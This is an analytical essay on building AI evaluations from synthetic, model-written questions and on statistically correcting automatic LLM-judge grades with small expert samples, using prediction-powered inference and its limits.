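Edited drafts, guideline graphs and templates start from something an expert wrote. A language model can also write a whole item, including the reference answer, from a textbook or a folder of reports. Such an item is synthetic if no expert checks it individually.

Synthetic items cost almost nothing. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier et al., 2025) generated sets of multiple-choice questions in seven subjects for under $2 per set. At $100 an hour, $2 buys 72 seconds of a specialist's time. It is harder to establish whether a score on such a set means the same as a score on items that qualified people wrote.

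### From a document to a set of questions

YourBench is free software from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the University of Illinois. The user supplies documents, and the software turns them into questions in four steps:

1. It converts PDFs, Word files and web pages to plain text, adds written descriptions of any images, and splits the text into passages that each stay on one topic. A model also summarises the whole document.
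2. Several models from different companies read each passage together with the summary, because a passage such as a table can be hard to interpret alone. They write questions of various types and difficulties, and decide how many the passage can support. For questions that combine facts from different places, they get several passages at once.
3. Each model also has to supply an answer and quote the words in the passage that support it. A program scores how closely each quotation matches the passage, from 0 to 1, and drops the question unless its average score is above 0.85.
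4. The software then removes duplicates, since models that read the same passage often ask the same thing. It turns each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups the questions whose similarity exceeds 0.9, and keeps one from each group.

The citation check in step 3 catches invented quotations but not a real quotation attached to a wrong answer. A model could copy a sentence about the adult dose of a drug, give that dose as the answer to a question about children, and still get a perfect citation score.

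The last step also affects what the set measures, because each surviving question counts in proportion to the size of its group. A topic with ten generated questions has ten times the weight of a topic with one. The weighting therefore reflects how often the models generate questions about a topic, rather than an expert author's judgment of what matters in the subject.

Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators check 2,000 questions written from documents published after 1 March 2025, with three people rating each question. About 85% were valid, meaning most raters found them clear, sensible and answerable from the passage and its quotations. These criteria don't directly require the reference answer to be correct.

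OpenAI's o3-mini wrote valid questions 96% of the time, but they tended to be routine and similar to one another. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, though a slightly smaller share were valid.

### How well synthetic sets reproduce known results

The usual test of a synthetic set is to give the same models a human-written set on the same subject and compare the results. Shashidhar and colleagues did this for seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy and anatomy. They used YourBench to generate a set for each subject from a few Wikipedia pages in under five minutes. Eight models answered both versions. They scored lower on the generated questions, but their average scores put them in the same order on both versions, a rank correlation of 1.

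That perfect correlation rests on only seven data points. Shashidhar and colleagues report 56 pairs of scores, from eight models on seven subjects, so averaging by model should give eight points. The paper's main text doesn't explain why there are seven.

Across the 56 individual pairs, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.38. Some subjects may have been harder in one version, which would not necessarily change how models rank within a subject. But teams usually generate questions about a field to get a score for that field, and these results give little reason to trust such a score.

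The lower scores may mean that the new questions are harder, as Shashidhar and colleagues conclude, but invalid questions also lower scores. If 15% of the questions were invalid, as in the annotators' sample, a model that answers 80% of valid questions correctly would score about 68%, or 72% if it matched the answer key by chance on a quarter of the invalid ones.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, using 100 passages from each of 12 existing sets of human-written questions. A model listed the topics in each passage that could make difficult questions, then wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. The justification was meant to discourage wrong answers, and the final set omits it.

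Thirteen models were tested on both versions. When the multiple-choice questions came from a mix of five generators, the rank correlation between the models' results on the synthetic and human-written questions was 0.91. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, so the synthetic questions reproduced the order of the models better than their scores.

The rank correlation for the same mix of generators fell to 0.61 with open-ended questions. Majurski and Matuszek say that none of their findings depend on the format, but a team that relied on a synthetic ranking would find it much less reliable if the questions were open-ended, as professional work mostly is.

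Six subjects of MMLU-Pro were also recreated from free textbooks, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the only generator. This is a better test for expert-built sets because most of the other passages are short and general.

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write new items for MMBench, a test of how well models answer questions about images. Software searches the web for recent images that suit each task in the original test, and several models write questions about them. Each update produces about 5,900 items, takes one to two hours and costs about $30, or half a cent per item. People who checked the answers by hand found 96.06% of them correct.

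The table compares the four tests. The last column uses one score for each model on each subject, task or source of questions.

| Synthetic version of | Models compared | Rank correlation, overall scores | Correlation, individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven MMLU subjects | 8 (7 data points) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 12 question sets, multiple choice | 13 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Six MMLU-Pro subjects | 13 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
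| MMBench | 6 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

A high rank correlation is easy to get when the models differ widely in ability. Majurski and Matuszek evaluated models ranging from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly.

Suppose a model's score on a synthetic set typically differs by 4 points from its score on the expert-built set it replaces (an assumed figure), and these errors are independent between models. The typical error in the gap between two models is then √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points. The synthetic set would correctly order two models almost every time if they are 20 points apart, 96% of the time if they are 10 points apart, and only 70% of the time if they are 3 points apart. Close models are hard to rank on any small set, but generating more questions doesn't fix this error, because it comes from what the questions are about and how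 the generator writes them.

MMBench-Live is a slightly harder test because its six models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored between 74% and 83%. With six models, a rank correlation of 0.83 means either that three pairs of adjacent models swapped places or that one model moved two places and two others moved one. The top two models are 0.06 percentage points apart, or about four questions out of 5,900.

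On MMBench-Live's questions about an image's overall content, the four older models scored between 92% and 97%, while two newer Qwen models scored 80% and 82%. The newer models may be worse at this, they may format answers differently, or the questions may have faults that only the newer models expose. A ranking can't show which explanation is right, so somebody would have to read the questions to find out.

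### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer limits how high a good model can score. Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, p the share of sound items that a model gets right, and q the share of faulty items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Its score is then

score = (1 − e) × p + e × q

A model that always answers correctly has p = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 1 − e. The measured gap between models A and B is

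gap = (1 − e) × (p_A − p_B) + e × (q_A − q_B)

The earlier example of a set with 15% faulty items assumed that neither model matched a wrong reference answer, so the faults only shrank the gap. If the worse model matches the wrong answers more often, the faults can reverse the ranking. Suppose 7.5% of the reference answers are wrong, model A is truly 2 points better than model B, and B matches the wrong answers 30 points more often than A. A's measured lead is then 0.925 × 2 − 0.075 × 30 = −0.4 points, which puts B ahead.

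The next table shows how much more often B has to match the wrong answers to overtake a model that is truly 2 points better.

| Faulty share | Where the figure comes from | Highest score for a model that is always right | Difference that reverses a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | MMBench-Live, checked by hand | 96.1% | 49 points |
| 7.5% | Textbook questions for MMLU-Pro subjects | 92.5% | 25 points |
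| 15% | YourBench, if every invalid question has a wrong answer | 85% | 11 points |

A difference of 49 points is unlikely, but 11 points is quite possible if B comes from the same family as the generator and has learned the same mistakes.

The 7.5% error rate comes from Majurski and Matuszek, who read 120 of their textbook questions and found 111 completely accurate. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 4% to 14%.

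Two of Majurski and Matuszek's published examples suggest that the checking itself needs a specialist. One is a physics item about how a short-lived particle satisfies the rule that its energy multiplied by its lifetime must be at least ħ/2. The reference answer gives a lifetime that makes this product at most ħ/2, which reverses the rule. They marked the item correct and present it as a good one.

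The other example is a chemistry item about the film that protects stainless steel. They marked its answer, chromium oxide, wrong partly because the textbook says only "an oxide layer". But the film is chromium oxide, so a chemist would have accepted that part of the answer. Comparing an answer with the source document is therefore not the same as checking whether it is true.

One argument for synthetic items is that the error rate in the textbook questions is close to MMLU's 6.5%. Majurski and Matuszek expect that a second model could catch most of the bad questions by checking each one for faults during generation, and that a stronger generator might make fewer mistakes. A 2026 frontier model would probably do better than gpt-oss-120b on textbook material.

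### What the generator and its documents leave out

A model can write questions only about what it learned in training or what is in the documents it is given. The Wikipedia pages used for YourBench's astronomy questions explain astronomy, but they don't describe how an astronomer decides that a night's data are unusable. Much of the value of an expert's question comes from this kind of tacit knowledge.

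*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a system from Tencent and Fudan University that generates much longer items. It has produced 16,665 work tasks in 40 professional fields. Experts describe a type of work once instead of writing each task. A teacher, for example, might describe how to mark a class test, group the mistakes and prepare explanations for the pupils. The description lists the files needed, the decisions involved and the work to hand in.

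A program then searches the web for real files that fit the description and puts them in a folder. A model examines the folder and records verifiable facts, such as the columns and totals in a spreadsheet. It uses these facts to write the task, a hidden solution plan and about 22 grading criteria. Code checks the criteria that have exact answers, and a model judge scores the rest. The same description can produce many tasks because each new folder contains different material.

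To test whether real files matter, the researchers also had a language model invent files for the same descriptions. The real folders held 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types as the invented ones. They also spread information across more of the folder, whereas the invented folders put most of it in a few obvious files. DAYJOB's tasks are hard partly because they require finding the relevant facts among many files, so model-written folders would leave out much of that difficulty.

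Tencent and Fudan built WorkForge for training, and their evidence is about that use. A Qwen model's GDPval score rose from 45.5 to 73.6 after it was trained on recorded attempts at WorkForge tasks. Selecting the attempts with both a model judge and code checks worked better than using either alone. On Agents' Last Exam, the model trained on attempts selected by both scored 22.1, compared with 15.6 for the model judge alone and 14.9 for code alone.

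These results show that models can learn something useful from the tasks, but not that the tasks would make a reliable test. A model can learn from thousands of tasks even if some have wrong criteria, because the good tasks outweigh the bad. In a test, the same wrong criteria lower the scores of models that did the work correctly. To use these tasks for evaluation, a team would need to know how many are faulty and whether success on them predicts success on tasks that professionals wrote.

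A generator that starts from the answer can sometimes produce a problem it couldn't solve. For example, a program could take a real workbook of share prices, multiply one price by 100 and add the question of whether the reports are ready to send. The program can record the correct answer because it introduced the error, however hard that error is to find. This would recreate part of DAYJOB's fund-reporting task at almost no cost. But someone who knows the work still has to choose errors that really happen and judge which are serious enough to stop the reports.

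### How filtering and wording change the difficulty

Automatic pipelines often use one model to check another's questions, and this changes which questions are kept. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions, 75 of which have wrong reference answers, and a second model answers them all, agreeing with the reference on 90% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones.

If the team keeps only the questions on which the second model agrees, it gets about 840, and fewer than 1% are faulty. But it also loses about 92 sound questions, the ones that were hardest for the second model. That model would score close to 100% on the rest, so the set can't measure how much better a stronger model is.

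If the team instead wants hard questions and keeps only those the second model gets "wrong", much as Humanity's Last Exam did, about 160 remain, and 42% of them are faulty. Neither filter separates hard questions from questions whose reference answer is wrong.

MMBench-Live checks the generator's answer to each question against a second answer and keeps the item only if the two match. The generator also writes a plan for working out the answer with software tools, such as one that reads the text in an image. The tools carry out the plan and report their findings in words, and a language model without access to the image uses those words to produce the second answer. This guards against the generator describing something that isn't in the image, and it may help explain the 96% accuracy. It also removes any question that the tools can't handle, including good ones.

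The best reply to this problem is that the checker can have information the tested model lacks. In both document-based methods, the models that write the questions have the source passage, while the tested models have to answer from memory. A checking model with the passage can confirm answers it would not have produced without it. This works well when the passage contains the answer, but it doesn't help with a question such as whether to discharge a patient, for which the passage supplies the facts but not the judgement.

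A generator's style also affects difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote such long questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the correlation between these scores and scores on human-written questions fell to 0.28. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail gives models clues to the answer. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions, the correlation was 0.82. A team can therefore avoid the worst results by first testing its generator on subjects that already have human-written questions. Majurski and Matuszek add that the method isn't yet suited to evaluating the best models, which need subtler and harder questions.

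### Whether generators favour their own family

A model might do better on questions that it or a closely related model wrote, because the questions reflect knowledge, phrasing and mistakes that it shares. There is less evidence for this than for the other problems, and the expert-edited drafts in DoLoMiTes showed no sign of a large effect.

A result from Majurski and Matuszek could reflect a related bias. Llama 4 Maverick reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without their passages. Of all the generators, it also produced the multiple-choice questions that best matched the "human" ranking, with a correlation of 0.92. Part of that match may come from the same model having worded both sets of questions. This is less likely, however, because Majurski and Matuszek found little difference when they tried two other models for the rewording.

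Shashidhar and colleagues deal with the risk by mixing questions from many model families. This dilutes any one family's advantage but leaves the habits that all the models share. Rankings from two synthetic sets can therefore be closer to each other than to rankings from human-written questions. When Majurski and Matuszek generated open-ended questions from two research papers, the two sets ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between their open-ended questions and human-written ones had been only 0.61. The source documents were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a high correlation between two synthetic sets is weak evidence that either is right.

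A team can measure favouritism directly if two families each write half the questions:

favouritism = (A's score on A's items − A's score on B's items) − (B's score on A's items − B's score on B's items)

Suppose model A scores 70% on its own items and 64% on B's, while model B scores 66% on A's items and 65% on its own. A scores 6 points higher on A's items than on B's, and B scores 1 point higher. Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels any difference in difficulty between the two halves and leaves a combined advantage of 5 points for models answering their own items. The test needs no expert time, but it can't detect a bias that both model families share.

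### Can models design a whole evaluation?

Writing a question about a given passage is easier than deciding what a new evaluation should measure and how. The evaluation-design task in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested models on the harder job.

METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluation designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. The summary also describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run. The models have improved, but not enough to replace the people who design METR's evaluations.

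In another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic filtering relies on the same kind of judgement when a model picks out the best open-ended items. These tests concern AI research and philosophy, so they are only indirect evidence about medicine or law. They also provide little evidence about routine question writing, where models already do much better.

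### Which items a team can generate now

The answer depends mostly on whether something other than the generator's own opinion can settle what is correct.

| Kind of item | What settles the answer | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stated in a reliable document | The document | Choosing the documents and checking a random sample |
| Question about an image that tools can answer | The tools' output | Checking a sample, including some rejected questions |
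| Work task with a planted error or a calculated result | The program that made it | Describing the work, choosing realistic errors and trying some of the tasks |
| Professional judgement, such as whether to discharge a patient | Qualified people | Writing the situation and the rubric |
| Problem too hard for the best models | A proof, a calculation or a specialist | Writing or checking every item that a program can't verify |

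Even for the first two kinds, the evidence supports using synthetic items to distinguish models that differ widely in performance, or to get a quick first look at a field that has no test. It doesn't support using them to choose between two models that perform similarly, or treating a score as the true success rate.

Checking a sample is cheap. If a specialist reads 59 randomly chosen items and finds no faults, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the items are faulty. At five minutes per item (an assumed figure), the check takes about five hours and costs about $500 at $100 an hour.

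If the sample does contain faults, a specialist can read every item. Reading 500 items at the same pace would take 42 hours and cost about $4,200, or a little over $8 each, compared with roughly $220 for each of GPQA's questions. This comparison favors the synthetic items, because five minutes is enough to check a fact against a textbook but not a question as hard as GPQA's.

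## Correcting automatic grades with a small expert sample

Random checks work for grades as well as items. A model judge can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but its average may be several points too high or too low. If experts grade a small random sample of the same outputs, the average difference between their grades and the judge's shows how much to correct the judge's overall average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI).

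### How the correction works

Suppose a model produces 2,100 outputs, each for a different item. The judge grades all of them, and experts grade a random 100. The judge passes 70% of the 2,000 outputs that no expert has seen. On the other 100, the judge passes 74 and the experts pass 62, so the judge is 12 points too generous. The corrected score is 70 − 12 = 58%:

corrected score = judge's average on the rest + (experts' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

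The same formula can be rearranged:

corrected score = experts' average on the sample + (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

The experts' grades alone would give a score of 62%. But the judge passed 74% of the sample and 70% of the rest, which suggests the sample happened to contain better outputs than usual. The correction therefore lowers the score by 4 points.

This second version also shows why a poor judge doesn't bias the result. Because the sample is random, the difference between the judge's average on the sample and its average on the rest averages zero over many possible samples. That leaves the experts' average on the sample, which is an unbiased estimate of the score they would have given all the outputs. This is true even if the judge rewards long answers or grades at random.

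The team also doesn't need to know why the judge is wrong. Correcting directly for a suspected bias can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of machine-written summaries on which correcting for length lowered a judge's success rate at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. People had also given longer summaries higher scores, so the judge's preference for length was partly right.

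### How much the judge's grades are worth

A poor judge doesn't bias the score, but it does add random error. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by multiplying the second term by a weight, λ:

corrected score = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The term in brackets averages to zero, so the score stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance.

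The best λ depends on these quantities:

- n is the number of outputs that experts grade.
- N is the number of further outputs that only the judge grades.
- σ is the standard deviation of the experts' grades, and σ_J that of the judge's.
- ρ is the correlation between the judge's and experts' grades on the same outputs. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if the judge's grades have no linear relationship to the experts'.

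The variance of the corrected score is then

σ² ÷ n − 2λρσσ_J ÷ n + λ²σ_J² × (1 ÷ n + 1 ÷ N)

The first part is the variance with expert grades alone. The second is the reduction from the judge's information, and the third is the noise the judge adds. The total is smallest when λ = ρ × (σ ÷ σ_J) × N ÷ (n + N), which gives

variance = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (n + N))

Dividing n by the second bracket gives the number of expert grades needed for the same precision without a judge. The table shows this number for 100 expert grades and 2,000 additional judge grades. The intervals are for a model that passes half the items.

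| Correlation, ρ | What the 100 expert grades are worth | 95% interval | Worth with unlimited judge grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 100 | ±9.8 points | 100 |
| 0.4 | 118 | ±9.0 points | 119 |
| 0.7 | 188 | ±7.2 points | 196 |
| 0.9 | 437 | ±4.7 points | 526 |

At ρ = 0.7, using the judge saves about 88 expert grades, or $8,800 if each takes an hour at $100. Even unlimited judge grades would save little more, because the team would still have only 100 expert grades to estimate the judge's errors from.

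The choice of weight matters most when the judge is weak. Suppose the judge's and experts' grades have the same spread and ρ is 0.4. With λ = 1, the estimate from 100 expert grades and the judge is only as precise as one from 80 expert grades alone, so the team would do better to ignore the judge. With the best weight, about 0.38, the estimate is as precise as one from 118 expert grades.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts PPI with another approach, which treats the judge as a faulty measuring instrument and estimates its error rates. For pass-or-fail grades, the standard correction is

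true score = (judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

Suppose the judge in the first example passed 58 of the 62 outputs the experts passed, and 16 of the 38 they failed. The error-rate correction gives a score of 54%, compared with about 60% for PPI with the best weight. The correction is equivalent to PPI with λ = 1.94, when the best value is 0.60, and it makes the estimate from the 100 expert grades as precise as one from about 45 expert grades alone, instead of 145. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that correcting a judge by its error rates beats expert grading alone only under some conditions.

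### Why high agreement is not enough

Teams usually report how often a judge agrees with experts, but the same agreement rate can correspond to very different correlations. The next table assumes unlimited judge grades and a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of outputs, with errors split equally between wrong passes and wrong fails.

| Model's true score | Correlation, ρ | What 100 expert grades are worth |
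|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 278 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 238 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 190 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 125 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 100 |

When a model passes almost every item, an automatic judge can agree with experts most of the time without being able to spot a bad answer. The judge therefore saves less expert time as a set approaches saturation. The same happens when a model fails almost every item, so the judge saves as little expert time at a score of 10% as at 90%.

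GDPval's automatic grader agrees with experts 66% of the time. If every verdict were simply "better" or "worse" and both were equally common, the correlation ρ between its grades and the experts' would be 0.32. Combining 100 expert grades with 2,000 from the grader would then give an estimate about as precise as 111 expert grades alone. Replacing the grader with a second expert, at 71% agreement, would raise this only to about 120.

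Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of judge and found an average gain of about 1.5 times at ρ² = 0.4 and 2.3 times at ρ² = 0.6. Arawjo advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2 and recommends at least 30 expert grades for each model or condition. With very few expert grades, estimates of the judge's error and the best weight become unreliable.

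### Comparing two models

An uncorrected judge can be especially misleading in comparisons, because it may overrate one model more than the other. Arawjo gives a constructed example with two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. One version writes shorter, plainer feedback and is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. The judge gives higher scores to longer feedback and rates the plainer version 0.08 points lower. Correcting the judge's scores with human grades for 15 outputs from each version changes the estimate to 1.43 points in favour of the plainer version, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge would have passed an ordinary check, since its agreement with the human grades was 0.83 out of 1.

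Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the correction on six sets of machine translations. With one judge, the uncorrected 95% intervals for the gap between two systems contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human grades alone.

To compare two models, the team subtracts one model's grade from the other's on each item, once using the experts' grades and once using the judge's. With many judge grades, the share of expert grades saved is about the square of the correlation between these two differences. A judge that can tell good answers from bad ones may still be poor at telling two good answers apart, and would then save few expert grades.

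### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the correction can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. A hundred expert grades with the correction then give an estimate at most as precise as 200 expert grades alone, however many outputs the judge grades.

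The proof first shows that no other unbiased method using the same pass-or-fail grades is more precise than PPI with the best weight, so the gain can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²). It then shows that ρ² is at most one half for such a judge, so the largest possible gain is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2.

An example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 items right and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10. The judge's grades are most informative if it correctly fails all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly fails 10 right ones. Half of its fail verdicts are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8. If it instead made its 10 errors by passing the 10 wrong answers, it would pass everything and its grades would be useless. The best-case gain approaches two as the model's score and the judge's accuracy both approach 100%.

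The result depends on four assumptions:

- The experts' and judge's grades are all pass or fail.
- Experts grade a simple random sample of the outputs.
- The method is unbiased and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the item.
- The judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

Dorner and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict. PPI's gain is still at most a factor of two if the judge, after recalibration, is no more accurate than the model.

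In their experiments on MMLU, the judge's own answers served as the answer key. The gain stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4's gains came close to two for some models but never reached it. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities on MMLU, its gain slightly exceeded two for a model about 5 points less accurate. These models are now old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so stronger judges don't remove it if the models under test improve as quickly.

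Using a weaker model as the judge and its answers as the key can also reverse a ranking, as wrong reference answers can in a synthetic set. If two new models are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, the better one scores lower, because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and those answers are marked wrong.

### Ways around the limit

The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's error rate is only a fraction ε of the model's, the largest possible gain with PPI rises to 2 ÷ ε. A judge with a quarter of the model's error rate could therefore make 100 expert grades worth up to 800.

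Expert-built sets have an advantage here because the judge often has a rubric or reference answer that the tested model never sees. In DAYJOB's fund-reporting task, checking whether a memo reports an overstatement of about $25.7 million is much easier than finding the mispriced shares among 13 files. Time spent writing a rubric can therefore save time on grading later. This advantage is smaller when a rubric misses much of what matters, as Mazeika and colleagues found with design work.

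Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the votes of 32 judges with the full range of human opinion on three sets of language questions. The panel matched human opinion about as closely as two to four randomly drawn human labels per question would. Li, Yu and Li estimate that a panel with any number of similar judges added would be worth at most about four human labels per question.

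Another option is to make stronger assumptions. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small set of trusted grades to learn how to convert a judge's scores into trusted grades, then apply that conversion to several AI systems. On 4,961 prompts and five systems, with trusted grades for 5% of outputs, they ordered pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at 14 times lower cost. This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit because ordering systems correctly can take far fewer grades than estimating each score precisely, and because the method assumes that the judge's errors follow the same pattern for every system. Landesberg and Narayan test that assumption with a small trusted sample from each system, and the test correctly flagged a system designed to violate it.

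### Grading hours and writing hours

The correction reduces the time experts spend grading, but not the time they spend writing items. The 2,100 outputs in the worked example need 2,100 items, which at 17 hours each would take experts 35,700 hours to write and cost about $3.6 million. A typical expert-built set has far fewer items for the judge to grade.

The next table applies the method to the 117-item set that $200,000 buys, assuming a ρ of 0.7, one hour per expert grade, and ten models that each pass about half the items.

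| Expert grades per model | Total grading hours | What the grades are worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, with no judge | 300 | 30 | ±17.9 points |
| 30, with a judge | 300 | 47 | ±14.3 points |
| 60, with a judge | 600 | 79 | ±11.0 points |
| All 117 | 1,170 | 117 | ±9.1 points |

Even with a perfect automatic judge, the corrected estimate can't be more precise than one based on 117 expert grades, because there are only 117 items. A team that tests one model should usually have experts grade every item, since writing the items took 1,989 hours and grading them all takes only 117 more hours. The correction is more worthwhile when the team tests many models, or when the items come from a source that requires less specialist time.

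Synthetic items cost little to produce, which makes them an obvious source, but the corrected score then measures performance only on the generator's questions. If experts grade a model's outputs on a random 100 of 2,100 synthetic items, the corrected score estimates the score they would have given it on all 2,100. The correction can also account for wrong reference answers if the experts grade without relying on them. However, expert grades won't show how the model handles cases the generator leaves out, which might include an urgent-care patient whose symptoms point to two different conditions.

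Having experts grade outputs on their own items while the judge grades outputs on synthetic items doesn't solve this. Suppose the judge passes 85% of outputs on the synthetic items, and on 100 expert-written items the judge passes 60 and the experts pass 50. With λ = 1, the formula gives 85 − 10 = 75%. That is 25 points above the experts' 50% pass rate on their items, just because the generator's items were easier. Angelopoulos and colleagues require both groups of outputs to come from the same distribution, which isn't the case here.

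A biased choice of outputs causes the same problem within a single set. If experts grade only the outputs in their favourite subjects, or only the short ones, the judge's error on those may differ from its error on the rest. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's instructions after seeing where it disagrees with the experts, because the judge would then fit those outputs unusually well and the correction would be too small. Tuning the judge on separate outputs first avoids this.

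### Choosing which outputs experts grade

A team can send experts more of the outputs on which the judge seems unreliable, as long as every output has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The team then weights each expert correction by 1 divided by that chance. If an output had a one-in-five chance, its correction counts five times, because it also represents four similar outputs that the experts didn't see.

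*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses this kind of sampling to decide when an expensive grader is worth paying for. Such methods do not meet the second assumption of Dorner and colleagues' proof, but the gains may still be modest. When Dorner and colleagues combined the correction with sampling from separate groups of items, the combination still rarely more than doubled the value of the expert grades for the best models.

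*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to websites where people compare two models' answers and earlier votes affect which models appear next. A better automatic judge lets the site choose fewer pairs at random and favour cheaper comparisons. In simulations, this cut costs by up to 53%. But Sargent and colleagues prove that unless the judge is perfect, the site must keep choosing some pairs at random for the ranking to stay reliable.

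In their Metric Match study, Unell and colleagues choose outputs for a different purpose. They want to know how reliable a judge is, measured by how closely its scores follow those of human raters, and not what score the tested model deserves. The method has four steps:

1. The judge and several other models score every output.
2. A program calculates how closely the judge's scores follow the other models' scores across the whole set.
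3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the experts can afford to grade, and picks the one where this relationship is closest to its value for the whole set.
4. Experts grade that subset, and the team calculates how closely the judge follows the experts.

This works if a subset that is typical of how the judge's grades compare with other models' grades is also typical of how they compare with people's. Unell and colleagues tested the method with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, covering stories, news summaries and medical text. The average error in the estimates of the judges' reliability was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human grades for the same accuracy.

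The advantage is less dependable in any single use. When Unell and colleagues averaged the errors over 40 trials, their method beat random selection in 84% of cases, but it did so in only 54% of individual trials. The method also gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller typical error. The experts' grades on the chosen subset therefore can't simply be put into the PPI formula, which relies on random selection.

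Metric Match is most useful when a team has very few expert grades for screening judges. With five grades, it did better than random selection in 57% to 64% of individual trials, depending on the measure of reliability. With 30, the minimum that Arawjo recommends for correcting scores, it did better in only 50% to 55%. A team that plans to collect 30 grades can draw them at random and use the same grades to check the judge and correct its scores.
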